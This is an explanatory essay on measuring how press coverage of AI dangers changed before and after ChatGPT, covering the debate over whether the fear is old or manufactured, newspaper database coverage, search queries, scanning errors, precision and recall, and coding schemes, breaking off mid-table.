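# Did public concern about AI dangers grow before 2022? Measuring the history of AI warnings in news and documents

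## The dispute over when public concern about AI began

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from lost jobs, faked images and electricity bills to loss of control, the possibility that people will be unable to direct or stop powerful AI systems. The most extreme worry is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Warnings of existential risk were widespread in newspapers in 2023, within months of OpenAI releasing its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and they surged again in September 2026. People disagree about how old these warnings are. Some commentators think they arose in the last few years and were spread by AI companies or a sensationalist press. Others reply that the same warnings have circulated for decades. Both sides rely mostly on memory and selected examples, although newspaper archives, surveys and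 official documents could partly settle the dispute.

The dispute resumed when Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people took Hubinger's statement for either a blunder or "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing.

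### The case that the fear is recent or manufactured

The bluntest charge is that the chief executives of AI companies made up the danger to sell their products. Katja Grace, who co-founded the research project AI Impacts, hears that many people believe this and wrote a rebuttal, *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*. Critics who publish on the subject mostly make a narrower claim, that the companies profit from the fear, whoever had it first. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue AI agents win press attention and impress investors. The news site Zeteo paired that essay with one by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the threat is real.

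Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that companies consuming hundreds of billions of dollars have to persuade investors that they are selling the most powerful technology in history. A machine that could end civilisation could presumably also handle routine tasks such as email. Coxon had insisted that his warning was no marketing stunt, but Serazio replies that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, "intentional or not". Richard Seymour makes a similar argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), borrowing Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, and adds that people in technology have been making such claims for years. Both articles are mainly about how the fear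 helps the companies now, not when it began, so a reader could accept both arguments and still believe that the fear is a century old.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, comes closer to dating the change. He writes that cigarette makers responded to the evidence against them by calling for more research, while AI executives warn of catastrophes that have not happened. In his view, these warnings make discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and make the companies seem like the only ones able to handle what they build. He dates the shift to spring 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Before then, he argues, policymakers who spoke of AI risks meant proven ones. He writes that documents from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 never list societal collapse as a risk, but that by September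 2023 the Commission's president was repeating a warning about extinction.

Anyone can check that claim by reading the documents. Even if it is true, it is only about governments, which may be the last to take up an idea. Kayser-Bril thinks the executives probably saw how powerful the story was and "pushed ahead", rather than inventing it themselves.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, gives the fullest account of fear of AI as an event of one year in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*. Her account begins in June 2022, when a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, told reporters that the company's language model was sentient, a claim that met with scepticism. After the launch of ChatGPT, the first articles dealt with copyright and with students cheating. She places the turning point in February 2023, when the New York Times columnist Kevin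 Roose described an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Two open letters followed, one asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and the other ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By June, TIME had "The End of Humanity" on its cover. Weiss-Blatt writes that donors were behind the letters, mainly from effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate where money does the most good. By her count, its organisations have put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014.

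The 2014 date is hard to reconcile with the idea that the panic was created in 2023. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* has a similar problem. In it, Weiss-Blatt presents the warnings of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as marketing, but one of her examples is a 2016 remark about friends who talk, when drunk, of AI attacking humanity, and OpenAI had no chatbot to sell then. Her evidence on how the fear reached a mass audience is quite persuasive, since she can name the articles, the letters and the people who paid, but she does not give a before-and-after count of articles. Weiss-Blatt (2026) keeps to her view in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, a review of a documentary film, where she still writes of a "well-oiled machine" behind AI panic.

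### The long record and its two uses

Grace replies that she has been close to the people who worry about AI since at least 2009, a year before the founding of DeepMind, six years before OpenAI and twelve before Anthropic, so the heads of those companies cannot have invented the worry as advertising. This argument is hard to rebut, and it also suggests that the early worriers were sincere, since they had no AI product to promote. But it relies on one person's memory of her own circle, and it doesn't show whether today's executives use the worry to promote their companies. A reader commented under Grace's post that the idea was obviously not "invented" for hype, but could not "immediately say no" to the claim that companies are "using" it for hype.

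The Pessimists Archive collects old alarms about new technologies, in the belief that looking back at old fears cures new ones. It lists supporters who back it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress". An Archive article on the mathematician Norbert Wiener, which the technology magazine Freethink reprinted as *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, presents his mid-twentieth-century warnings alongside those of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. It ends by joking that this time, like last time, it is different. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose endorsement the Archive displays, concludes that the present panic "is not even the first for AI". Another endorser, the AI researcher Andrew Ng, wonders whether today's statements about extinction will end up on the Archive's website too.

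This use of history is flawed because a collection of moral panics leaves out warnings that proved right, such as those about asbestos, so it can't be used to work out what fraction of past warnings came to nothing. Wiener also feared what would happen as machines became much more capable, so the decades of weak machines that followed did not test his warning. The age of a warning is not evidence for it either, since people have sincerely held false beliefs for much longer than seventy years.

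A view about when the fear began does not commit anyone to a view about whether it is justified. An old fear can also become useful to someone later, so some writers both call the fear old and criticize the AI industry's part in the debate. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, accuses the industry of setting the terms of the debate, but also calls Coxon's claims "nothing new", citing Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, finds apocalyptic warnings throughout the history of technology and also suspects the industry of issuing a new one whenever AI drops out of the news.

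### What "public concern" can mean

Much of the confusion arises because people use "public concern" to mean at least four different things: how much the press writes about AI, what share of that coverage contains warnings, how many specialists are worried, and what the public tells pollsters.

The obvious measure for the press is the number of danger articles published each year, meaning articles that a stated rule counts as warning of harm from AI. Weiss-Blatt's account is about this number, though she tells it through examples. But a raw count also rises when newspapers write more about AI overall, even if the share of articles that warn of harm stays the same.

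The share of AI coverage that warns of danger can therefore fall while the number of warnings rises. For example, a newspaper might publish 100 articles about AI in one year, 10 of which warn of danger, and 600 a few years later, 30 of which do. The number of warnings triples, but their share of AI articles halves, from 10% to 5%. Their share of all articles would roughly triple if the paper published about as many articles in both years. A claim about "the share" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which share it is.

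Percentages of coverage are also easy to misread. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which 13% concerned positive uses of AI. The other 87% did not necessarily warn of danger, because headlines can be neutral. Data from early 2023 alone also cannot show whether the press was gloomier then than in 2013.

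Specialists can worry for years without much press coverage. Grace recalls about twenty people in the South Bay, near San Francisco, who cared about the danger in 2009, besides a larger number who commented on blogs. A group that size could double or triple without changing a count of newspaper articles. Conversely, one famous signatory can prompt hundreds of articles in a week when no specialist has changed their mind.

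Poll results depend on the questions asked. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey from around the time of Coxon's post in which 77% of respondents worried about rising electricity rates and 64% said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. These people are concerned about AI in an ordinary sense, but their answers don't show that they fear extinction.

The view count of Coxon's post, widely quoted in September 2026, measures reach and belongs to none of the four. Jan Leike's "nearly identical" post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had roughly one million in its first two days. Lichtenberg thinks the timing made the difference, because by September the public was already angry about data centres and ready to listen. He also cites the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term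 for the process by which a claim comes to seem more plausible just because people keep encountering it. This can happen as easily to a true claim as to a false one, so a hundredfold difference in reach doesn't show which warning was better founded.

### Continuity and growth

Continuity means that similar warnings recur through a period without a long gap. Growth means that a named measure, such as the number of danger articles or their share of all articles, rises. Both can be true at once. If a newspaper prints two warnings a year for twenty years and then two hundred in a single year, people who say the warnings are nothing new and people who remember a sudden increase are both right.

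Grace argues for continuity and Weiss-Blatt for growth. These positions are compatible, so much of their disagreement over dates is only apparent, but they do disagree over whether the danger is real. Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 63* (2026) includes both views. It traces pessimism about AI to a 1966 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good, then quotes the legal philosopher John Danaher, who says that the idea lived mostly in niche communities until better models led people to start "picking [the idea] up off the shelf". None of these accounts settles what happened just before ChatGPT, because they are consistent with a jump in concern after either a flat period or a long rise.

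Public concern can also decline, or appear to. On 19 March 2026, Aventine announced that AI doomerism had "gone mainstream". Five days later, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, said that extinction had been all anyone in AI wanted to discuss a few years earlier, but that people had since moved on. Both may have been right, because they meant different warnings. Aventine's examples were an essay about jobs, a fictional report of a financial crisis and a false rumour that AI agents were developing a private language, while the Centre was writing about human extinction. A count of "AI warnings" for that month that didn't separate the two kinds would have supported either headline.

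### Corpus, codebook, precision and recall

In studies that count texts, the corpus is the set of texts searched or counted, such as every issue of one newspaper or all the articles in a database that contain a certain phrase. The codebook is the written set of rules that people or programs use to label each article. For example, the rules must specify whether the label "danger article" covers a story about job losses, a review of a film about killer robots, or a column that mentions extinction only to mock the idea.

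Precision and recall measure how well a search or an automatic classifier works. Precision is the share of the articles it selects that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant articles that it selects. Suppose a corpus of 1,000 articles contains 50 danger articles under the codebook, and a search returns 40 articles, 30 of which are danger articles. Precision is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and recall is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Precision is easy to estimate because the researcher only has to read the 40 articles the search returned. Recall is much harder to estimate because the missed articles are among the 960 that nobody has read.

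*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a recent review of peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, shows all of this in practice. In September 2024, the reviewers searched Scopus and Web of Science for phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They got 233 records, or 188 after removing duplicates. Their inclusion rules, a very short codebook, required a paper to be in English and to deal primarily with existential risk and AI's role in it. Reading the abstracts left 110 papers, and reading the full papers left 81. By the reviewers' criteria, the search had a precision of 81 out of 188, or about 43%. Its recall is unknown because the review gives no count of relevant papers that used other words.

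The choice of corpus matters here as much as the search. Bareis and colleagues repeat an earlier finding that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, but they deliberately excluded those sources to examine claims that had passed peer review. The resulting 81 papers suit their question but would be a poor guide to when people first began to worry about AI.

Low recall distorts a trend little if it stays about the same from year to year, but a change in recall can look like a change in concern. If the search in the example above finds 30 of 50 danger articles from 2015 but only 5 of 50 from 1995, because writers in 1995 used other words for the same fear, the count rises sixfold even though the number of danger articles is the same.

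## Finding the articles: archives and search terms

Most news databases start around 1980, so they can't be used to check whether people were already warning about AI in the 1950s. The New York Times is an exception because its archive is searchable back to the first issue in 1851. Fast and Horvitz relied on it for *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) because no other corpus showed a general audience's view of AI so far back.

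### What the archives hold

According to The New York Times' *New York Times Archived Articles and TimesMachine*, the newspaper's website search covers headlines, article text, author names and index terms from 1851 to today. It includes the full text of articles published after 1980 but only excerpts of some older ones, so it may miss a warning in the tenth paragraph of a 1964 article. The excerpts link to TimesMachine, a collection of scanned issues that ends in 2002.

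Researchers often use the paper's API instead, which lets a program request records in bulk. According to API Evangelist's *The New York Times Article Search API*, it returns headlines, abstracts and lead paragraphs. Fast and Horvitz needed more than that, so they collected the web address of every article from January 1986 to May 2016, over 3 million, and downloaded the text from each page. They then kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

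The API also returns only ten articles per page and at most 100 pages per query, according to Harvard Digital Humanities' *Hacking the News*. A script that downloads and counts the results year by year would stop at 1,000 in any year with more matches, so a rising trend could appear to flatten just as coverage increased. Searching month by month mostly avoids this. API Evangelist's *The New York Times Archive API* describes a second interface that returns the records of all articles in a given month since 1851. Counting these records gives the total needed to calculate matching articles as a share of all articles.

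Nexis Uni, Factiva and ProQuest's U.S. Newsstream are commercial databases that combine many publications, and most researchers reach them through a university library. Gilbert, Kim and colleagues compared these three and three others in *Evaluation of six news aggregator databases*. Factiva is the largest, with 30,000 sources, compared with 17,000 in Nexis Uni and 1,272 in U.S. Newsstream. But a database can list a newspaper without including its full text. The table shows what Gilbert and colleagues found for seven large American papers when they last updated their comparison in 2023.

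| Newspaper | Factiva, full text from | Nexis Uni | U.S. Newsstream (ProQuest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | June 1980 | full text from June 1980 | full text from June 1980 |
| Washington Post | January 1977 | none | full text from January 1987 |
| Wall Street Journal | June 1979 | abstracts only, from May 1973 | full text from January 1984 |
| Los Angeles Times | January 1985 | last six months only | full text from January 1985 |
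| Boston Globe | July 1987 | none | full text from January 1997 |
| Philadelphia Inquirer | October 1994 | full text from January 1994 | full text from January 1983 |
| New York Post | September 1997 | none | index entries only, 1998 to 2019 |

Nexis Uni also has abstracts of Times articles from January 1969 to May 1980, according to the University of Delaware Library. An abstract is much shorter than the article it summarises, so a search for "artificial intelligence" in Nexis Uni would probably show a jump in mid-1980 even if the Times used the term no more often than before.

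ProQuest sells a separate product for older newspapers, with searchable images of the Times's pages from 1851 until three or four years ago. Rutgers University Libraries' *New York Times (ProQuest Historical Newspapers)* notes that it includes illustrations and advertisements. One ProQuest edition adds a subject index for 1851 to 1993, which can lead researchers to articles about AI dangers whose wording they would not have guessed.

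The six databases that Gilbert and colleagues compared have article text but no scanned pages. Soothill and Grover (1997), in *A note on computer searches of newspapers*, had already complained that online text doesn't show how a story relates to the graphics or to its place on the page. A researcher using Nexis would not see, for example, that a sober report on robotics had been printed beside a still from *The Terminator*.

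Other tests of these databases found problems. Kaufman, Dykers and Caldwell (1993), in *Why Going Online for Content Analysis Can Reduce Research Reliability*, warned against treating online and manual searches as equivalent, because the way a newspaper uploads its articles can affect the results. Driedger and Weimer (2015), in *Factiva and Canadian Newsstand Major Dailies*, compared searches on one medical topic at different universities. Gilbert and colleagues cite their finding that a settings change in Factiva can alter the results for everyone at the same institution. The databases also lack most news websites that never had a print edition. Gilbert and Watkins (2020), in *A comparison of news databases' coverage of digital-native news*, looked for 47 such sites in four databases and found 14, only four of which had complete date coverage. This gap matters most for the 2010s, when these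 sites were a large part of the press.

### Archives that grow

A database that adds newspapers over time will show rising counts for almost any topic. Factiva has full text for three of America's ten largest papers in 1981, seven in 1988 and all ten from 2002, based on the start dates Gilbert and colleagues list. If each of the ten had printed ten articles about AI dangers every year, a search would return 30 for 1981, 70 for 1988 and 100 for 2002, even though no paper's coverage had increased.

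The simplest remedy is to search only papers that the database covers for the whole period. Dividing the number of matching articles by the total number in the database also partly helps, but a newly added tabloid may cover AI differently from the papers already there. Gaps in the archive can also produce a false dip. For example, ProQuest's text of the St. Louis Post-Dispatch is missing all of 1991.

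Archives change over time. Digging into Data once described the Times API as covering 2.8 million articles from 1981 onwards, but the API now goes back to 1851. A search of the earlier version for the first warning about AI could not have found one from before 1981. Vendors also add and drop titles without notice, so a published count is hard to repeat unless it comes with the database name, source list, exact query and search date.

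### Duplicates and syndicated copies

A news corpus can need a lot of cleaning before its articles are counted. For *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia* (2022), Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen studied how the New York Times and the Washington Post framed AI and automation from 1985 to 2020. Their search for "artificial intelligence" and "automation" retrieved 43,732 articles. Dropping those shorter than 500 characters, or roughly 80 words, left 33,732. Removing duplicates, which they attributed to data-processing errors, left 10,089. About 70% of the articles that passed the length filter were therefore duplicates, and a chart of the raw results would have counted mostly duplicates.

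Two of the study's article counts may be wrong, though neither changes the overall results. The first step removed exactly 10,000 articles, which is either a coincidence or a mistake. The study later takes every tenth article of the cleaned corpus and gets 1,039, about 30 more than a corpus of 10,089 would give.

Duplicate copies distort a trend when they are spread unevenly over the years. If the archive holds one copy of each article from 1990 and four of each from 2015, the raw count quadruples even if the number of distinct articles stays the same. Dropping short articles can also distort a trend. In the Times file on Nexis Uni, dropping articles under 500 characters would probably delete much of the 1970s, because the file has only abstracts for that decade.

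Cools and colleagues checked their list of articles against LexisNexis, which is good practice, but Nexis Uni did not include the Washington Post by 2023, so a student could not repeat the whole check there. They say they started in 1985 because earlier articles had not all been digitised, but this understates the digital coverage of the Times. Because their corpus starts in 1985, it can't show whether the warnings are older than that.

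Syndicated articles raise a different problem because each copy is a real publication. If twenty papers print the same agency report, it should count once in a measure of how many warnings journalists wrote, but twenty times in a measure of how often the public met a warning. Software can easily find exact copies, but editors often shorten agency reports or change the headline, so a better test is whether two articles share most of their five-word sequences.

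### Scanning errors

Digitising old newspapers introduces another kind of error. A ProQuest manager told The Harvard Crimson (2002) that the company put the Times online by scanning microfilm, making an image of each page and cutting the page into separate articles. Software then has to recognise the letters in the image, and it misreads some of them when the ink is faded or the scan is crooked.

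Text-recognition errors affect long search terms most. Suppose the software reads 98% of letters correctly and its errors fall at random. It would then read all five letters of "robot" correctly about 90% of the time (0.98 to the power of 5), but all 22 letters of "artificial intelligence" only about 64% of the time. Real errors cluster on badly printed pages, so these percentages are only illustrative. An article usually repeats its main terms, so the search has several chances to find them, but a brief warning in a long article may contain the term only once. Narrow newspaper columns also break long words across lines, and some search engines do not rejoin them.

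Misreadings can also add false hits. A capital I and a small l look nearly the same in many typefaces, so a search for "AI" in scanned pages can return articles about men called Al. If the quality of print and microfilm improves over the decades, searches will find a larger share of the relevant articles from later years.

### How the words changed

The computer scientist John McCarthy and his colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in the mid-1950s, so searching for it misses any earlier warnings. Journalists had been writing about computers for a decade by then. Martin's *ENIAC* (1995) dates the public announcement of that early electronic computer to February 1946. In a blog post on the coverage, Ian (2009) lists a 1948 Los Angeles Times headline about an "Era of 'Thinking Machines'" and a New York Times headline that begins "Mechanical 'Brain'". British papers also wrote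 of "brains". But Sandra, who quotes cuttings from 1947 on a mailing list about the history of computing, never found the phrase "giant brain" among them, so it may work better as a search term in American archives than in British ones.

Penn State describes research suggesting that the brain metaphor made people anxious about computers. It says the business-machine industry responded with a public relations campaign, including testimony before Congress, against the idea that electronic brains destroyed jobs. An article from that dispute could easily count as a danger article if the codebook includes job losses, but a search for "AI" would miss it.

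In the 1960s, much of the argument was about "automation", a manufacturing term that Cools and colleagues trace to a Ford executive in 1936, and "cybernation", which meant automation controlled by computers. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* describes widespread concern about flexible, "cybernetic" machines. Older terms remained in use, and *Imagining the thinking machine* follows the idea of a thinking machine in two magazines from the 1950s to the early 1970s. In the 1980s, companies sold "expert systems", programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. By the 2010s, journalists often wrote about "algorithms" or "machine learning" without using the word "intelligence".

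The subjects associated with AI also changed. Fast and Horvitz identified the keywords on Times articles that were most strongly linked to AI in each period. Their examples include "automation" and "space weapons" for 1986 to 1989, "search engines" for 2005 to 2009, and "driverless vehicles" and "doomsday" for 2010 to 2015. A keyword needed only two AI articles to qualify, so "doomsday" may come from very few articles and isn't strong evidence of growing fear.

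Some search terms have had other meanings. In 1944, newspapers called the German V-1 a "robot bomb", so a search for "robot" in that year returns war news. "AI" can also stand for artificial insemination. The Times has long printed the abbreviation as "A.I.", so a literal search for "AI" would miss every article that used only that form. The filter used by Fast and Horvitz may have searched this way.

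A fixed query therefore misses mostly old warnings, which favours the view that the fear is recent.

### Crépel and Cardon's query

Crépel and Cardon publish their full query in *Robots vs algorithmes* (2022), so readers can see what it would miss. They searched Factiva for articles from 2015 to 2019 in 47 general news sources, 27 of them American and 20 British. An article qualified if it contained "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning", "deep learning", or any word or phrase beginning with "algorithm" or "neural network". They excluded every article that mentioned "Amnesty International", "Weiwei" (for the artist Ai Weiwei) or "Air India", because these names produce false matches for "AI". This left 29,342 articles.

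The exclusions raise precision, but at a cost. Amnesty International campaigns for a ban on killer robots and against facial recognition, so an article that quoted it on either subject disappeared from the corpus even if "artificial intelligence" was in the headline. The query loses exactly the kind of article that a study of criticism wants. It would have been safer to apply the exclusions only to the ambiguous abbreviation:

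`"artificial intelligence" OR "machine learning" OR "deep learning" OR algorithm* OR "neural network*" OR (AI NOT ("amnesty international" OR weiwei OR "air india"))`

With this version, an Amnesty report on algorithms stays in, and an Amnesty report on prisons that contains only the abbreviation drops out.

The query also lacks the word "robot", although the study's title mentions robots. An article about robots taking jobs was included only if it also mentioned AI, algorithms or one of the other search terms. Fast and Horvitz included "robot" in their filter but not "algorithm", so they would miss an article about a biased hiring algorithm if the article never mentioned AI. Algorithms on the web were the largest single theme among Crépel and Cardon's critical articles. A reader who compared the two studies' results without allowing for the different search terms could wrongly conclude that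 newspapers had moved from one fear to another.

To check whether Factiva's archive had grown, Crépel and Cardon also searched the same sources and years for articles on art, culture, the economy and technology, which they expected to stay level. Articles on AI and algorithms rose by 163% between 2015 and 2019, while the control topics remained fairly stable. If Factiva had been adding large amounts of text from these newspapers, the number of art articles should have risen sharply too.

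This check takes little work and more studies should copy it, but it has limits. The comparison didn't remove Factiva's duplicate articles, which doesn't distort the results if every topic has the same proportion of them. However, a story that many outlets reprint or update online will have more copies than an exhibition review, and the source list includes both the Daily Mail and Mail Online. Control topics also can't reveal a change of vocabulary. If journalists in 2019 wrote "AI" where they would have written "software" in 2015, the AI count would rise relative to the art count even if they covered the same technology just as often. Crépel and Cardon do not claim that their corpus is exhaustive or representative.

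### Estimating precision and recall

To estimate precision, a researcher reads a random sample of the hits. If 150 out of 200 are relevant, precision is about 75%, with a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. The researcher should sample each period separately, because a search for "robot" has very different precision in 1944 than in 2014.

Sampling the articles that the query did not return rarely works for estimating recall, because so few of them are about AI dangers. The Times published about 100,000 articles a year over the period that Fast and Horvitz studied. If a query missed 20 danger articles in one year, a random sample of 1,000 articles from the rest of the paper would contain, on average, 0.2 of them.

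A second, much broader query makes it manageable to estimate how many danger articles the original query missed. Suppose the original query returns 400 articles for a given year, and reading a sample suggests that 100 of them are danger articles. A broad query for anything about computers, robots or automation returns 5,000 articles, including those 400. The researcher reads a random 300 of the other 4,600 and finds six danger articles, or 2%. That suggests about 92 missed articles and a recall of 100 out of 192, or 52%. Because the sample contained only six danger articles, the estimate is imprecise. A 95% interval runs from about 40 to 200 missed articles, which puts recall between about a third and 70%. Even that range is somewhat optimistic, because neither query can find a warning that uses none of the broad query's words.

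Another test is to collect warnings without using the search and see how many the query retrieves. They could come from the footnotes of histories, the Times subject index or a few months of scanned pages read in full. Histories tend to cite famous articles that use the standard terms, so they make a query look better than it is. Reading whole issues is slow but much fairer. Ideally, a researcher would do this for at least one early and one late period.

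### Widening a query with a computer

Researchers usually write their search terms from memory. In *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, King, Lam and Roberts found that people are very bad at this. They asked 43 people, mostly politics undergraduates at a selective college, for keywords that would pick out posts about Obamacare from 10,000 Twitter posts containing the word "healthcare". The median participant thought of eight. Together they produced 149 different words, 66% of which were each listed by only one person. In a second test, on the Boston Marathon bombings, the figure was 59%. No two people gave the same list.

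The choice of list also changed the findings. King and colleagues used each of the 43 Boston lists to select posts, then measured the average tone of each selection. Depending on the list, a researcher could have concluded that posts about the bombing were very negative, slightly negative or fairly positive. A list drawn up to study "AI risk" could presumably skew the results just as easily.

People are much better at recognising a good keyword than at recalling one, and the method King and colleagues propose uses this. It starts with a reference set of documents that are certainly on the topic and a larger search set that may contain more of them. The researcher trains several classifiers to tell the two sets apart, then runs them on the search set. Some documents in the search set resemble the reference set so closely that a classifier assigns them to it. These mistakes are useful because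 the misclassified documents are probably on the same topic but use different words.

The program then splits the search set into these likely matches and the rest, and compares their vocabulary. A word that appears in 5 of 10 likely matches and 15 of 50 other documents goes on the list of suggested keywords, since 50% is more than 30%. To rank the words, the program uses four counts: *a* likely matches and *b* other documents that contain the word, and *c* likely matches and *d* other documents that lack it. With the settings that King and colleagues chose, the score is proportional to

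*a*! *b*! / (*a* + *b* + 1)! × *c*! *d*! / (*c* + *d* + 1)!

which is largest when a word separates the two groups cleanly. The researcher picks useful words from the ranked lists, adds them to the query and runs the program again.

The researcher's judgement remains essential. In one test, King and colleagues ran a simplified version of their method once, without anyone intervening. It suggested sensible terms such as "prayforboston" and "fbi", but it listed "tsarnaev", the surname of the two Boston Marathon bombers, as typical of unrelated posts.

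For AI, the reference set could be twenty known warnings from the 1960s, and the search set every Times article from that decade that mentions computers or machines. The program might then suggest "cybernation" to someone who had never heard the word. Each period needs its own run, because a program trained on articles from 2015 will suggest words from that year. The main obstacle is getting the text. Factiva and Nexis Uni limit downloads to 100 articles, U.S. Newsstream limits them to 180,000 words, and bulk access to any of the three costs extra.

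### A query for each period

The query below is for ProQuest's historical file of the New York Times, which covers almost the whole period in one product and so avoids the break around 1980. Each row keeps the terms above it and adds more. The asterisk stands for any ending.

| Years | Distinctive phrases to add | Common words to add | False hits to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1955 | "electronic brain\*", "mechanical brain\*", "giant brain\*", "thinking machine\*" | robot\*, cybernetic\* | V-1 bombs |
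| 1956–1969 | "artificial intelligence", "machine intelligence", "intelligent machine\*", cybernation | automation | routine labour disputes |
| 1970–1985 | "expert system\*" | none | advertisements; the company Thinking Machines |
| 1986–2009 | "neural network\*", "machine learning", superintelligen\* | AI, "A.I." | Steven Spielberg's 2001 film *A.I.*; brain research |
| 2010–2022 | "deep learning", "killer robot\*", "autonomous weapon\*", "language model\*" | algorithm\*, chatbot\*, "facial recognition" | share trading; phone reviews |

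The distinctive phrases are rare enough in most years to search alone. The common words would return far too much, so an article that contains only those should also have to contain a word suggesting harm:

`(distinctive phrases) OR ((common words) AND (warn* OR danger* OR threat* OR fear* OR menace* OR peril* OR risk* OR "out of control" OR "take over" OR obsolete OR replac* OR enslav* OR extinct* OR doom*))`

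For 1940 to 1955, the first bracket contains the four phrases in the top row, joined by OR, and the second contains robot\* and cybernetic\*. The search returns candidates to read, many of which will not count as danger articles under any codebook.

Changing the list of search terms between periods can create a jump in the number of articles found. The researcher can measure this effect by running both the old and new lists on the years just before and after each change. If the new list returns 40% more articles for 1986 than the old one, a 40% rise between 1985 and 1986 may come entirely from the change of list. Searching for every term in every year avoids the problem but returns more false hits to read.

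Even this query would miss a columnist who feared that "the computers" would one day give the orders, unless one of the listed terms appeared nearby. Adding "computer" would catch that column along with a huge number of other articles about computers, and the harm words would not exclude many of them, since "risk" and "replace" are common in business news. Sarcastic or understated warnings often contain no harm word. The query would also miss many cartoons, because software recognizes lettering inside drawings poorly or not at all. This is a particular problem for the 1950s, when jokes about electronic brains were common. The query also covers only one newspaper, and the people Katja Grace remembers worrying about AI in 2009 mostly wrote on blogs.

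## What counts as an article about AI danger

After a search returns articles, researchers have to decide which ones warn of danger. They have used very different rules, often on the same newspaper. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) notes that the New York Times is the dominant source in six of the most comprehensive studies of AI coverage. When two studies differ on how alarmed the press was, the reason may therefore be their rules rather than what journalists wrote.

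### Paragraphs, headlines and word lists

Fast and Horvitz counted an article as expressing a concern if at least one of its paragraphs did. They paid three people to read each paragraph that mentioned AI or robots and tick any of seven concerns it expressed. A concern counted if at least one person ticked it. They chose paragraphs over sentences because a sentence may refer to AI only as "it", and over whole articles because people too often miss the relevant passage in a long article.

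Fast and Horvitz define loss of control as "Humans lose control of powerful AI systems", and one of their examples is Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. Five other concerns are about harm: lost jobs, military uses, machines without ethics, a "singularity" (a runaway advance in machine intelligence) that hurts humanity, and harmful mergers of people and machines, such as cyborg soldiers. The seventh is that AI is advancing too slowly. A total of all seven would mix complaints about slow progress with fears of harm. They avoid this by charting each concern separately.

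Crépel and Cardon judged only the headline. They counted it as critical if it was negative and explicitly about a computing system, such as an algorithm, an AI or a robot. Critical headlines included "Robots put jobs at risk" and "Robot lawyers: how humans can fight back". "AI to create more than 7m jobs" did not count, nor did a headline predicting that AI would transform the work of lawyers, although a lawyer might find that as worrying as the one about robot lawyers. Headlines are quick to judge and show what an editor thought would catch a reader's eye, but the rule misses every warning printed under a neutral headline.

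In practice, the selection was looser than the rule. Crépel and Cardon trained a program on hand-labelled headlines to find the remaining critical articles. Its results include "YouTube, the Great Radicalizer", a headline that doesn't mention an algorithm, and a story few readers would call a warning, about a Korean master of the board game Go who retired because AI "cannot be defeated".

In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) used a dictionary, a list of words and phrases that a program searches for, to identify risks in 3,098 articles from the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo. The dictionary covers four "data risks": surveillance, data bias, cyber-crime and cyber-war, and "information disorder", meaning false or misleading content. Its entries include "privacy", "racism", "cyber-attack" and "fake news". It does not cover extinction, loss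 of control or unemployment, so an article predicting the end of humanity would count as mentioning a risk only if it also contained a listed term such as "privacy". Nguyen and Hekman acknowledge that their list of risks is not exhaustive.

A dictionary search also counts words regardless of their meaning in context. Nguyen and Hekman separately grouped the articles by vocabulary, and 55.5% of those in the group on AI weapons counted as referring to data bias, compared with 29.7% of those on healthcare. One of the dictionary's words for data bias is "discrimination", which in the law of war means telling soldiers from civilians. This may explain part of the difference, though some of the weapons articles may have been about biased data.

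### The ten frames of Cools and colleagues

A frame is the angle from which an article presents its subject. Cools and colleagues read every tenth article in their cleaned corpus of New York Times and Washington Post articles, 1,039 in total. They marked the passages about AI or automation and noted the causes, consequences, moral judgements and metaphors in them, which gave 1,937 coded passages. Without a list of frames set in advance, they then grouped the codes into ten recurring frames. They found no frame in 76 articles, which were mostly plain company news.

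The table gives the ten frames with the ratings that Cools and colleagues assigned, from most utopian to most dystopian.

| Frame | Rating | How the article presents the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Gate to heaven | +++ | a cure-all that may free people from work |
| Helping hand | ++ | a tool that assists people |
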